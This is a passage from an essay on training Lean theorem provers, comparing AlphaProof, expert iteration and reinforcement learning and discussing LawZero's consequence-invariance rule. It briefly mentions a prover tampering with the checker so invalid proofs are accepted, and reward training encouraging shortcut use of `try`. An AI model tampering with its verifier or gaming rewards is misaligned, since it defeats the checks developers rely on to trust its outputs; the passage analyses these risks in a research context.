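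An unsolved target problem has no proofs to train on, so test-time reinforcement learning starts by creating easier variants of it. Gemini receives the target statement along with examples drawn from 791 pairs of problems and variants. It writes simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and a separate program adds more by changing the target's hypotheses or goals. The process repeats for up to 15 rounds, building new variants from promising ones, and produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the usual training loop on the variants and the target together until it proves the target.

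Suppose a proof needs five unusual steps and the model gives each one a 1% probability. It would get all five right about once in 10 billion attempts. If practice on the variants raised each probability to 20%, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts.

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's scores at four levels of compute. The first two use search alone.

| Average compute per problem | miniF2F test set | formal-imo | Putnam test problems |
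|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with two minutes on one chip, AlphaProof did far better on the Putnam problems than the best earlier prover in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved 5.3% of them. But DeepSeek had also trained its prover with reinforcement learning, so this gap doesn't measure what reward training adds to prediction.

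Hubert and colleagues emphasize the gain of about 15 points between the 12-hour search and the longest test-time training, but the training also used 1,000 times as much compute. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours of search, a 360-fold increase, raised the formal-imo score by 10.5 points, or about 4.1 points for each tenfold increase. If search had kept improving at that rate, it would have reached about 56% with 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3% that AlphaProof achieved by training. The same calculation for the Putnam problems gives about 53%, against 56.1%. These estimates are probably too high, because search tends to yield less as the easier problems run out. But Hubert and colleagues report no search of that size, so nobody can tell how many of the 15 points came from learning and how many from the extra compute.

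*Aristotle* (2025), which describes another prover, comes closer to a fair comparison. Aristotle attempts a problem and its proposed lemmas. If the problem remains unsolved, it retrains on its search traces and tries again. With this retraining, it solved difficult problems that the original model had not solved with the same search budget. The paper doesn't report how many, and the search budget may not include the compute used for retraining.

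Some of AlphaProof's gains may also be due to Gemini, which generates the problem variants. If one of these variants happens to be the key lemma, the idea came from a general-purpose language model and AlphaProof supplied the proof. Hubert and colleagues found that the results depend on the number and quality of the variants.

### The 2024 olympiad

Informal solutions to the historical problems may have been in the pretraining data, which leaves some doubt about those results. The July 2024 IMO avoided this issue because Hubert and colleagues stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organizers released the questions. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

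Four of those problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, with two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning for each. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) notes that 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. Only five contestants solved problem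 6, but they had just two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole competition.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped mark the solutions, was impressed that the program could find such a "non-obvious construction". Silver and Sutton go further, writing that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in a way quite different from human mathematicians. Its published proofs do look strange. In one Putnam proof, a variable is named `and`. Its proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO has just two tactics. The first applies a weighted form of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is the usual first step for humans. The second passes the rest to an automatic inequality solver, with some facts about cubes as hints, where a person would write out the algebra. In this example, at least, the main idea is familiar and only the way AlphaProof finishes the calculation is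 unusual.

AlphaProof has since become a component of larger systems. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a research agent in which language models call AlphaProof to prove individual subgoals.

### What else changed along with the reward

AlphaProof shows that a prover can still improve greatly after it has learned what it can from Mathlib. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward, because several other things changed at the same time.

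| | Supervised stage | Main reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Theorems in Mathlib | About 80 million translated statements and 3,500 that people wrote in Lean |
| Source of the proofs | Humans | Mostly AlphaProof's own search |
| Training examples processed, counting repeats | About 2 million | About 4 billion |
| Compute | About 10 TPU-days | About 80,000 TPU-days, plus about 100,000 to produce the statements |

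The change of problems could account for much of AlphaProof's improvement. Mathlib is a library of general results, and its proofs seldom resemble solutions to competition problems. A model trained only on Mathlib may therefore do badly on olympiad problems, whatever the training method. The main loop trained AlphaProof on tens of millions of problems that were much more like the test problems.

The scores by subject fit this explanation. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 72.6% of the algebra problems in formal-imo, 75.7% of the number theory and only 20.3% of the combinatorics, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics. In the sample of IMO problems, it correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra, 76.9% of the number theory and 33.3% of the combinatorics at the first attempt. So AlphaProof did worst in the subject where its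 practice problems were probably least reliable. This isn't conclusive, since combinatorics may be harder to handle in Lean for both the translator and the prover.

The search is another complication, because AlphaProof trained on proofs that the model found with the help of up to 16,000 simulations, rather than proofs it would have written by itself. Part of what it gained was therefore the ability to quickly find proofs that had previously taken a long search.

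A supporter of reward training can reply that AlphaProof's training method was also how it got its proofs. No one had tens of millions of Lean proofs of competition problems for a model to imitate. Hubert and colleagues could produce statements in bulk, and Lean could check any proof of them, so learning from successful attempts was a practical way to turn the statements into training data. That was a good reason to build AlphaProof this way, but it doesn't show that a model would have done worse if it had learned to predict equally good proofs from another source.

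To separate the effects, developers would need a control run with the same problems, compute and search but without the repeated feedback. They would freeze the supervised model and let it search for proofs of the 80 million statements. They would then train a fresh copy once, by prediction, on all the proofs that Lean accepted, and compare it with AlphaProof at the same search budget. If the copy came close, the practice problems and the compute would explain most of the gain. If it fell far behind, Silver and Sutton would have strong evidence that training data must improve along with the model. The copy would probably fall somewhat behind, because the frozen model solves almost no olympiad problems and would mostly find proofs of easy statements, but the size of the gap is unknown.

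Even this run would use the checker to select from the model's own attempts. Testing the purest form of Bengio's claim would require training the same network on a similar number of proofs that it had no part in finding, such as human proofs or theorems derived from Lean's rules. Hubert and colleagues report neither run. Each could take about as much compute as AlphaProof's main training, and they describe training on that scale as likely beyond the reach of most academic groups.

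## The view that prediction and reward training shade into each other

The control run proposed for AlphaProof would be hard to classify as either prediction or reward training. Its fresh copy of the model learns only by prediction, as Bengio asks. But Lean selects the successful proofs for the copy to learn from, which is how a reward works.

On a third view of the dispute, imitation of human proofs and reinforcement learning are two ends of a range with no sharp line between them, and expert iteration, which trained AlphaProof to suggest tactics, lies somewhere in the middle. The argument comes mainly from papers on the mathematics of fine-tuning language models, not from Bengio or from Silver and Sutton. The loose labelling in NanoProof also appears elsewhere. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counts an early use of expert iteration in Lean as reinforcement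 learning, while *Prover Agent* (2025) lists the two as separate mechanisms.

### Imitation as a narrow kind of reward

One formula covers both ends of the range. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training on a pool of attempts maximizes

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log \pi(y).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to proof $y$, $\mu(y)$ is how often that proof occurs in the pool, and $R(y)$ is its reward. In ordinary supervised training, people supply the pool and every proof in it has a reward of 1. In expert iteration, the model supplies the pool, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if Lean rejects it. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

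Supervised training can also be seen as a form of reward training. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a developer could run supervised training by trial and error. The model would write proofs until one exactly matched the human proof, and training would then make that proof more likely. On average, this gives the same update as ordinary imitation, but it would be far too slow to be practical.

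On this view, imitation is reward training with a very narrow reward. For `flip_and`, it would reward only the human-written three-tactic proof, although Lean also accepts `exact h.symm`. A checker allows any valid proof to be rewarded, so the model can also learn from theorems that have no human proof.

### Raising the chance of success, or its logarithm

Let $P$ be the probability that a single attempt at a theorem is valid, which is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all valid proofs $y$. The *gradient* of a quantity, written $\nabla$, is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the quantity fastest. The plainest form of reinforcement learning, known as policy gradient or REINFORCE, samples attempts from the current model and multiplies each attempt's $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ by its reward. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, the average over all attempts, failures included, is

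$$\sum_{y\ \text{valid}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_{y\ \text{valid}} \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla P.$$

Training on accepted samples averages over the successes alone. Among these, proof $y$ turns up with probability $\pi(y)/P$, so the average becomes

$$\sum_{y\ \text{valid}} \frac{\pi(y)}{P}\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \frac{\nabla P}{P} = \nabla \log P.$$

Policy gradient raises the chance of success, and training on accepted samples raises the logarithm of that chance. For a single theorem, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length.

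When a model trains on many theorems, the lengths of the gradients matter because they determine which theorems dominate the training. Policy gradient gives every theorem's $\nabla P$ a weight of 1. Maximizing $\log P$ gives it a weight of $1/P$, which is 2 for a theorem that the model proves half the time and 100 for one that it proves once in a hundred attempts. GRPO, a popular algorithm that researchers class as reinforcement learning, lies in between. Davis and Recht find that an idealized version of it raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$, which gives the same two theorems weights of 2 and about 10.

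*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the number of attempts per theorem also moves a method along this scale. Suppose training makes $N$ attempts at each theorem, averages over the successes and skips the theorem if there are none. The weight is then $(1-(1-P)^N)/P$. With one attempt, this equals 1, which is exactly policy gradient. With eight attempts, a theorem that the model proves once in a hundred tries gets a weight of about 7.7, and with unlimited attempts it gets the full 100. A developer can therefore move from one objective to the other just by increasing the number of attempts.

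This doesn't make expert iteration the same as predicting human proofs. Davis and Recht note that $\log P$ can be naturally read as the likelihood of observed data only if the problem has a single correct answer, and theorems usually have many proofs. They see no reason to prefer the logarithm to $P$ itself.

The match with $\nabla \log P$ is exact only while the samples come from the current model. Expert iteration usually collects a large batch of samples and then takes many training steps on it, so the model drifts from the version that generated the batch. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) identify this as the key difference from standard reinforcement learning, which keeps collecting fresh samples. They describe a round of expert iteration as a case of expectation-maximization, an older statistical method. One step filters the model's samples, and the next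 trains the model on the remaining samples with supervised learning. In the ideal case, no round can reduce a certain lower bound on $\log P$.

### Conditioning on a valid proof

The filtered samples have a Bayesian interpretation. Take the original model $\pi_0$ as a prior over proof attempts, and treat Lean's acceptance as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over proofs,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,v(y)}{P_0},$$

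where $v(y)$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, and $P_0$ is the original model's chance of success. A prover can draw from this distribution without any training, by sampling from the original model and throwing away whatever Lean rejects.

Reinforcement learning can aim at nearly the same distribution. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's outputs, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The objective is then

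$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting the definition of $\pi_\beta$ turns the objective into

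$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term is constant, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this argument is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference, a common way to approximate Bayesian posteriors.

With Lean's verdict as the reward, the formula multiplies the probability of each valid proof by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves that of each invalid proof unchanged, then rescales. As the penalty shrinks, that factor grows without limit and the probability of invalid proofs approaches zero. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove that the resulting distribution converges to the exact posterior.

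Suppose a model can write only three proofs of a theorem. It writes an invalid proof with probability 0.90, valid proof A with probability 0.08, and valid proof B with probability 0.02.

| | Invalid proof | Valid proof A | Valid proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best model for reward with penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.768 | 0.186 | 0.046 |
| Best model for reward with penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.057 | 0.754 | 0.189 |
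| Conditioning on validity | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best models for reward without penalty | 0 | any share | the remainder |

Proof A stays four times as likely as proof B in every row but the last. Without a penalty, a model earns the same perfect score whether it keeps the 0.8/0.2 split, always writes A, or always writes B.

In practice, the training procedure breaks the tie. If the model stores one adjustable score for each proof and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the first policy gradient step raises A's score four times as much as B's, because A turns up four times as often. This widens the gap between them. Training on accepted samples would also widen it if it drew fresh samples at every step, since for one theorem the two gradients have the same direction. The ratio stays at four to one only if the model keeps fitting one fixed batch of filtered samples. So even when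 a method is called "supervised", whether the model keeps producing a rare proof depends on whether training draws fresh samples or reuses a fixed batch.

Kruszewski and colleagues give another reason why methods with the same target can end up with different models. Reinforcement learning with a penalty measures distance from the target by averaging over the model's own attempts, so valid proofs that the model never writes hardly count. Fitting filtered samples averages over the valid proofs instead. Suppose the target gives valid proof A a probability of 0.8 and valid proof B a probability of 0.2, and the model writes only A. The first distance is $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22, but the second is infinite because the model never writes B. If the model instead writes an invalid proof 50% of the time, A 40% and B 10%, the first distance is infinite and the second is only about 0.69. A real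 network can rarely match the target exactly, so the choice of distance affects which kind of error it makes.

The Bayesian result leads Korbak and colleagues to doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the models, while methods that approach a target distribution without maximizing reward work well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats penalized reward training as a Bayesian update of a predictive model.

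This supports Bengio's side less than it may seem to, because the result describes the best possible model under a penalized objective, and many developers who train models to reason drop the penalty. Kruszewski and colleagues set it to zero by default in their Lean experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

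### Why further gains must come from other theorems

After ideal conditioning, the model in the example writes a valid proof every time. A second round of filtering by Lean would reject none of its attempts at that theorem, so the probabilities of the two proofs would stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The first round only saved time, because the original model would have found one of the same two proofs after ten attempts on average.

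If expert iteration does more than save time, learning to prove one theorem must help with proving others. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, tested this in Lean with a model of 774 million parameters. Trained only on human proofs and related data from Mathlib, the model proved 46.7% of held-out Mathlib theorems with one search per theorem. One round of training on its own accepted proofs, together with a value estimate learned from its searches, raised this to 56.3%, and eight more rounds raised it to 62.6%. The training included no proofs of the held-out theorems, so the model must have applied what it learned from other theorems.

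Comparing the model that scored 56.3% with the one that scored 62.6% gives a rough, small version of the control run that AlphaProof lacks. The weaker model had learned from filtered proofs once, the stronger one repeatedly. But the stronger model also drew on eight more rounds of search, and a frozen model might have found some of the same proofs with more search.

Another experiment by Polu and colleagues addresses this more directly. They generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and gave the model proofs of 100 easy ones. They then compared expert iteration with repeated sampling from the same model without retraining. Of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, repeated sampling proved none and expert iteration proved six. Six is a small number, but ideal conditioning on those 800 inequalities alone could not have produced it, because there were no accepted proofs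 to condition on. Expert iteration proved the six after retraining the model on proofs of easier inequalities.

The supply of useful problems can run out. Singh and colleagues used the same filter-and-train method on Google's PaLM 2 models, with informal mathematics and programming problems. Training on the models' own correct solutions helped considerably more than training on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and they suggest this may be because the models overfit the small set of training problems.

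In practice, expert iteration also departs from exact conditioning. Polu and colleagues delete duplicate proof steps across all rounds, which they found important for stable training. In the three-proof example, deleting duplicate proofs would leave one copy each of A and B, so the model would move to 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. This favours rare proofs more than Bayes' rule would.

### What the verdict can change

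The label "reinforcement learning" is not very informative, so it is more useful to compare methods by what the checker's verdict can change. The table orders the main methods by the verdict's influence, from least to most.

| Method | What the checker's verdict can change | Whose proofs the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only, with sampling | Which finished proof the prover returns | Humans |
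| Frozen model that reads Lean's errors | Also what the model reads before its next attempt | No new ones |
| Value estimate learned from past searches | Also where later searches spend their time | Humans |
| One round of filtering | The tactic or proof model's weights, once | A frozen model |
| Expert iteration | The weights after each round, and so the next round's attempts | The previous round's model |
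| Online reinforcement learning | The weights after every small batch, often with failures counting against what the model wrote | The current model |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | The weights, for the sake of one target problem or a test set | The current model, working on the target and often its variants |

Bengio's claim in its purest form covers only the first row, and perhaps the second if the frozen model has never had reward training. AlphaProof's main loop belongs in the fifth row, although it also learns a value estimate from rewards, and its work on the hardest problems belongs in the last row. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) is an example of the sixth row, since its model writes groups of whole proofs and the results of Lean's checks serve as the reward.

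Developers can switch between the methods in the table without changing much else. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a system that shortens existing Lean proofs, uses the last three. In its online training, the reward for a valid proof is the fraction of the original proof's length that the model removed. Because this reward depends on length as well as validity, maximizing it isn't the same as conditioning on validity.

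### Does a verdict break consequence invariance?

LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids training that favours a Predictor because of the effects of its released answers. LawZero's papers contain good arguments both for and against the view that training on a checker's verdict breaks this rule.

Bengio and colleagues treat program outputs as facts, which supports allowing Lean's verdicts in the training data. "Lean rejected this script" can be included just as a measurement can. The formal version of the rule, which relabels future outcomes, also does not forbid this. Relabelling can swap heads and tails but not valid and invalid proofs, because the rules of logic determine which proofs are valid. Bengio and colleagues write that "the invariance is silent" where the past already determines an outcome.

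They also let developers add later observations to the dataset, as long as a separate training run uses the enlarged version. Polu and colleagues' expert iteration looks rather like this, since every round trains the same starting model on a larger collection of proofs.

Other passages count against it. The ban on feedback loops from a model's deployed outputs covers "on-policy" loops, and *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes its expert iteration as "on-policy training of the prover". Whether the ban applies depends largely on what "deployed" means. Practice attempts that never leave the training system are not deployed in the ordinary sense. Test-time reinforcement learning is harder to exempt, because the prover may be working on a problem a user has given it.

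Fornasiere and colleagues set a stricter standard, that the training signal "must be myopic, concerned only with making an accurate prediction" for the query at hand. Expert iteration on whole proofs is not myopic. In `flip_and`, expert iteration makes `apply And.intro` more likely because the next two tactics completed the proof, so the model learns to favour a step for its results. Fornasiere and colleagues also rule out objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance. AlphaProof does something close to this when it uses its value estimate to choose the proofs it will learn from.

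The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, judging proofs and writing them. A Predictor trained on verdicts would learn to answer 0 for the invalid proof in the example and 1 for both A and B. It would learn as much from rejections as from acceptances, because both are facts. Expert iteration discards the rejections and trains the model to write A or B. LawZero's wording clearly allows the Predictor to learn to judge proofs. The best defence of training a model to write them is that the model serves only as the generator, which LawZero holds to a looser standard.

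Unpenalized reward has a further problem as a training objective for the Predictor itself. The Predictor's objective must have only one minimum, as conditioning does, but unpenalized reward (the last row of the three-proof table) has infinitely many equally good solutions.

The lenient reading also assumes that logic alone decides the verdict, but the verdict is the output of a program running on a computer. If a prover could tamper with that computer, it could get invalid proofs accepted, and training on those proofs would reward it for an effect on the world.

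## The same prover before and after reward training

AlphaProof's practice problems, compute and source of proofs all changed when its reward training began, so its scores can't isolate the reward's effect. Other groups have published scores for one prover before and after a single stage of training, with the same search procedure and test problems. Training against a checker raised the score in nearly all of these comparisons, by anywhere from less than half a percentage point to more than ten. The size of the gain depends heavily on what the earlier model had already been trained on.

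### Provers that began with human proofs

GPT-f, a prover from OpenAI, worked in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained its 774-million-parameter model on the roughly 38,000 human proofs in Metamath's library and a small number of program-generated proofs. In each of two later rounds, they ran the prover on the training theorems, added the proofs it found to the training data, and retrained the model.

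Polu and Sutskever's larger model proved 42.56% of about 1,000 held-out theorems before retraining, with four searches per theorem. Two rounds of retraining on its own proofs barely raised the score, to 43.15%. It reached 47.21% only when they also trained the model to estimate which goals the prover would manage to prove, so the larger model benefited mainly from learning where to search. A smaller model, with 160 million parameters, improved from 34.79% to 38.34% after retraining on the new proofs alone.

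Two rounds of retraining improved the score about as much as doubling the number of searches per theorem. The retrained model scored 42.90% with two searches, about what the original model scored with four. Each of the two searches could explore twice as many goals, but doubling that limit made almost no difference when Polu and Sutskever tried it with four searches.

Two years later, Polu and colleagues ran nine rounds in Lean. On held-out Mathlib theorems, the last model beat the first-round model by 6.3 percentage points with one search per theorem and by 3.8 points with 64. On miniF2F's test problems, the score with 64 searches rose from 33.6% to 35.2% when the model practised only on Mathlib theorems, and to 36.6% when it also practised on generated inequalities and 327 exercises that people had written in Lean without proofs. Almost half of the improvement on these competition problems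 therefore came from adding more suitable practice problems.

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) replaced separate rounds with continuous training. Their 600-million-parameter model first learned from human proofs, and the Lean version also learned from some generated ones. Then some machines searched for proofs while others trained the model on the results, and the searching machines loaded the updated model every five minutes. The model still learned tactics by imitating accepted proofs, so this was a very fast form of expert iteration.

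On held-out Metamath theorems, continuous training raised the score from 55.8% to 65.6% with eight searches per theorem, and from 61.2% to 72.4% with 32. Eight searches with the new model found more proofs than 32 with the old one. The gain was smaller on miniF2F's test problems in Lean, where the score with 64 searches rose from 35.3% to 38.9% after one day of continuous training and to 40.6% after seven. The gain was probably smaller because miniF2F's problems are quite unlike most of Mathlib, while Metamath's practice and test theorems came from the same library.

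The improvement also took a lot of computation. Lample and colleagues put the supervised stage at 50 A100-days (an A100-day is one Nvidia A100 chip running for a day), the one-day run at 230 and the seven-day run at 1,620. The extra six days improved the result by 1.7 percentage points.

### Giving the old model the same computation

All of these scores compare the two models at the same number of searches but leave out the computation used for reward training. The old model could have used that computation to search for longer.

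Polu and colleagues compared expert iteration with a loop that only sampled from the first-round model. They also estimated how the sampling loop would have done if it had received the computation that expert iteration used for retraining and for proving practice theorems. Expert iteration still did better on held-out Mathlib theorems, and its lead grew as both loops ran longer. The estimate is an extrapolation, made by fitting a curve to the sampling results and shifting it. Their measure counts a theorem as proved if any version of the model has proved it so far, which slightly favours expert iteration because different versions tend to find different proofs.

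Lample and colleagues made a simpler comparison on Metamath's validation theorems. They let the frozen supervised model attempt these theorems as many times as a model that kept training. The training model was given the statements but not their human proofs. The frozen model levelled off at 66%, while the other passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. The frozen model used less compute, because continuous training took 16 chips on top of the 32 that ran the searches. But it had already levelled off, so 50% more searching would probably not have raised its score by eight points.

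Their most striking result bears directly on Bengio's idea of training on theorems generated from known rules. Lample and colleagues built a small proof system called Equations, which manipulates mathematical expressions with simple rules. A program generated random theorems with proofs, and the model learned to predict the proofs. It soon proved every theorem of this kind. They then tested it on 160 identities of the sort found in textbooks, such as

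$$\cosh(3x) = 4\cosh(x)^3 - 3\cosh(x).$$

The supervised model never proved more than 36% of these identities. A copy that kept training on its own proofs of them reached 91.3% after a similar number of attempts. So a model can predict the proofs of random theorems almost perfectly and still fail on most theorems that interest people. This experiment tried only one generator, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

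Lample and colleagues selected proofs by length as well as validity, keeping only the shortest proof of each goal. In smaller runs on the same identities, this gave a score of 78.1%, while training on all the proofs found gave 40.6%, not much better than the frozen model. Most of the gain therefore depended on a preference for short proofs, which goes beyond conditioning on validity. A developer could apply the same preference once to a fixed collection of proofs, without a feedback loop. But fresh samples also mattered, since updating the searching machines every five minutes worked better than updating them every hour or every six hours.

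### "Supervised" models that had already learned from Lean

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for three versions of one model. The base version was trained only on mathematical text and code, including formal proofs. The supervised version was then trained on 9.6 million sequences of Lean code. The last version added reinforcement learning on about 4,500 theorems that the supervised version could prove only some of the time. For each theorem, the model generated 32 proofs and was rewarded for those that Lean accepted.

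The table gives their scores on miniF2F's test problems when each version writes whole proofs without a tree search.

| Proofs sampled per problem | Base | Supervised | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | – | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 29.7% | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 3,200 | 39.2% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| 25,600 | – | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| 102,400 | – | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The gain from the base model to the supervised model is many times larger than the gain from the supervised model to the reward-trained one. However, Xin and colleagues expanded the supervised training data by expert iteration, so the supervised model had already learned from Lean's checks of generated proofs. The last column therefore shows what online reinforcement learning adds to such a model. The table can't separate the effects of imitation and reward, because no column shows a model trained on human Lean proofs alone.

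The base model is the closest to a pure predictor, although its prompt included three example proofs. With 6,400 samples per problem it solved 42.2%, six points less than the supervised model solved with 32 samples. Its score rose much faster with extra samples than the scores of the other two versions.

Xin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning improved the model's underlying ability, since the reward-trained model's advantage over the supervised model didn't fade as the number of samples grew. The advantage also remained when they used a tree search that favours unexplored proof states. With 102,400 samples, this search raised the supervised model to 59.0% and the reward-trained model to 62.7%.

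Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, started from the same base model but used eight rounds of expert iteration on 1.78 million formal statements, most of them machine-translated from problems in ordinary language. In each round, the current prover attempted 16 proofs per statement, and they trained a fresh copy of the base model on one accepted proof for each solved statement. With 32 samples per problem, the final prover scored 57.6% on miniF2F, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek's reward-trained version.

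Lin and colleagues describe this model as trained without reinforcement learning. That is accurate if "reinforcement learning" means only online methods, but the training proofs in every round were selected by checking them in Lean, and those for the first round came from DeepSeek's reward-trained prover. The result is good evidence that many rounds of this training on a large set of problems can beat a short stage of online reinforcement learning. It doesn't show much about a prover that has learned only from human proofs.

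They then trained the finished model further with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO, which DeepSeek had used, scores each new proof against the average for its group. DPO uses fixed pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

| Training after expert iteration | 32 samples | 3,200 samples | Average uses of `try` per proof |
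|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.7% | 1.50 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 10.89 |
| DPO with a penalty for length | 59.8% | 63.1% | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 5.16 |

GRPO's advantage falls from 3.0 points at 32 samples to 0.4 points at 3,200. The test set has 244 problems, so 0.4 points is one problem. Lin and colleagues suspect that reward training made the model's proofs less varied, which conflicts with what Xin and colleagues concluded from the DeepSeek models.

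The last column shows another side effect of reward training, more frequent use of `try`. In Lean, `try` runs a tactic and carries on even if the tactic fails. Reward training probably favours it because it lets a proof continue when an unnecessary step fails. Lin and colleagues regard its overuse as a shortcut that makes proofs longer and slower to check.

Changing the training data affected the scores about as much as these methods did. When Lin and colleagues added Mathlib proofs to the data for their sixth-round prover, its miniF2F score fell from 56.6% to 54.1%, while its ProofNet score rose from 13.3% to 15.6%. This makes it more plausible that much of AlphaProof's improvement came from practising on competition problems.

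*FormalML* (2025), which tests provers on missing steps in proofs from machine learning theory, gives a similar example. One round of expert iteration on about 88,000 problems extracted from five Lean libraries substantially improved DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, especially with a single attempt per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already received reward training, but on other kinds of problems.

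### Rewarding individual tactics

A reward for the whole proof doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, added a score for each tactic. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If Lean rejects it, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Suppose a model tries to prove `flip_and` with `apply And.intro` followed by the faulty `exact h.left`. The first tactic scores −0.05 and the second −0.1, so training discourages the mistake more than the sound step before it. Kim and Yun then subtract the share of successful attempts at that theorem to adjust for its difficulty.

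One of their starting points was DeepSeek's supervised model. Before doing any reward training of their own, they fine-tuned it on 500,000 proofs from STP, a project in which a model invents conjectures and tries to prove them. They also tested DeepSeek's own reward-trained version, so we can compare several ways of training the same model further. These are their scores with 32 samples per problem.

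| Model | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised | 46.2% | 14.3% |
| The same, after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised model, after imitating STP proofs | 54.9% | 16.8% |
| STP-tuned model, after rewards for whole proofs only | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| STP-tuned model, after rewards for whole proofs and tactics | 56.3% | 17.6% |

Imitating the STP proofs raised the miniF2F score by 8.7 points, nearly five times as much as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did. Rewards for whole proofs then added only 0.4 points on miniF2F and did not improve results on ProofNet, where the score with 64 samples fell from 17.7% to 17.6%. With tactic rewards, the ProofNet score reached 18.5%.

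These differences are small. ProofNet's test set has 186 problems, so the gain from 16.8% to 17.6% is between one and two problems, and repeated runs vary by up to 0.8 points. The reward stage was also short, with 10,000 training examples. Kim and Yun ran the same experiment on STP's own prover. With 64 samples, whole-proof rewards raised its miniF2F score by 1.2 points and the combined rewards raised it by 2.5, but neither improved its ProofNet score. The failure on ProofNet is therefore weak evidence against reward training in general, but it suggests that a brief reward stage adds little to a model that has already imitated many checked proofs.

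STP's proofs had come from a loop between a model and Lean, so the 8.7 points don't show what prediction achieves without feedback. Of the starting models compared so far, only those of GPT-f and Lample and colleagues had learned solely from proofs that people wrote or a simple program generated. The others had already learned from proofs that a language model found and Lean accepted.

| Starting model | Proofs it had learned from | Next stage | Gain in percentage points |
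|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | Human, with a few generated by a program | Two rounds of expert iteration, with a value estimate | 4.7 on Metamath, 4 searches |
| Polu and colleagues, first round | Human, plus its own accepted proofs | Eight more rounds, with extra problems | 3.0 on miniF2F, 64 searches |
| Lample and colleagues, supervised | Human and program-generated | Seven days of continuous training | 5.3 on miniF2F, 64 searches |
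| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised | Expert iteration | Online reinforcement learning | 1.8 on miniF2F, 32 samples |
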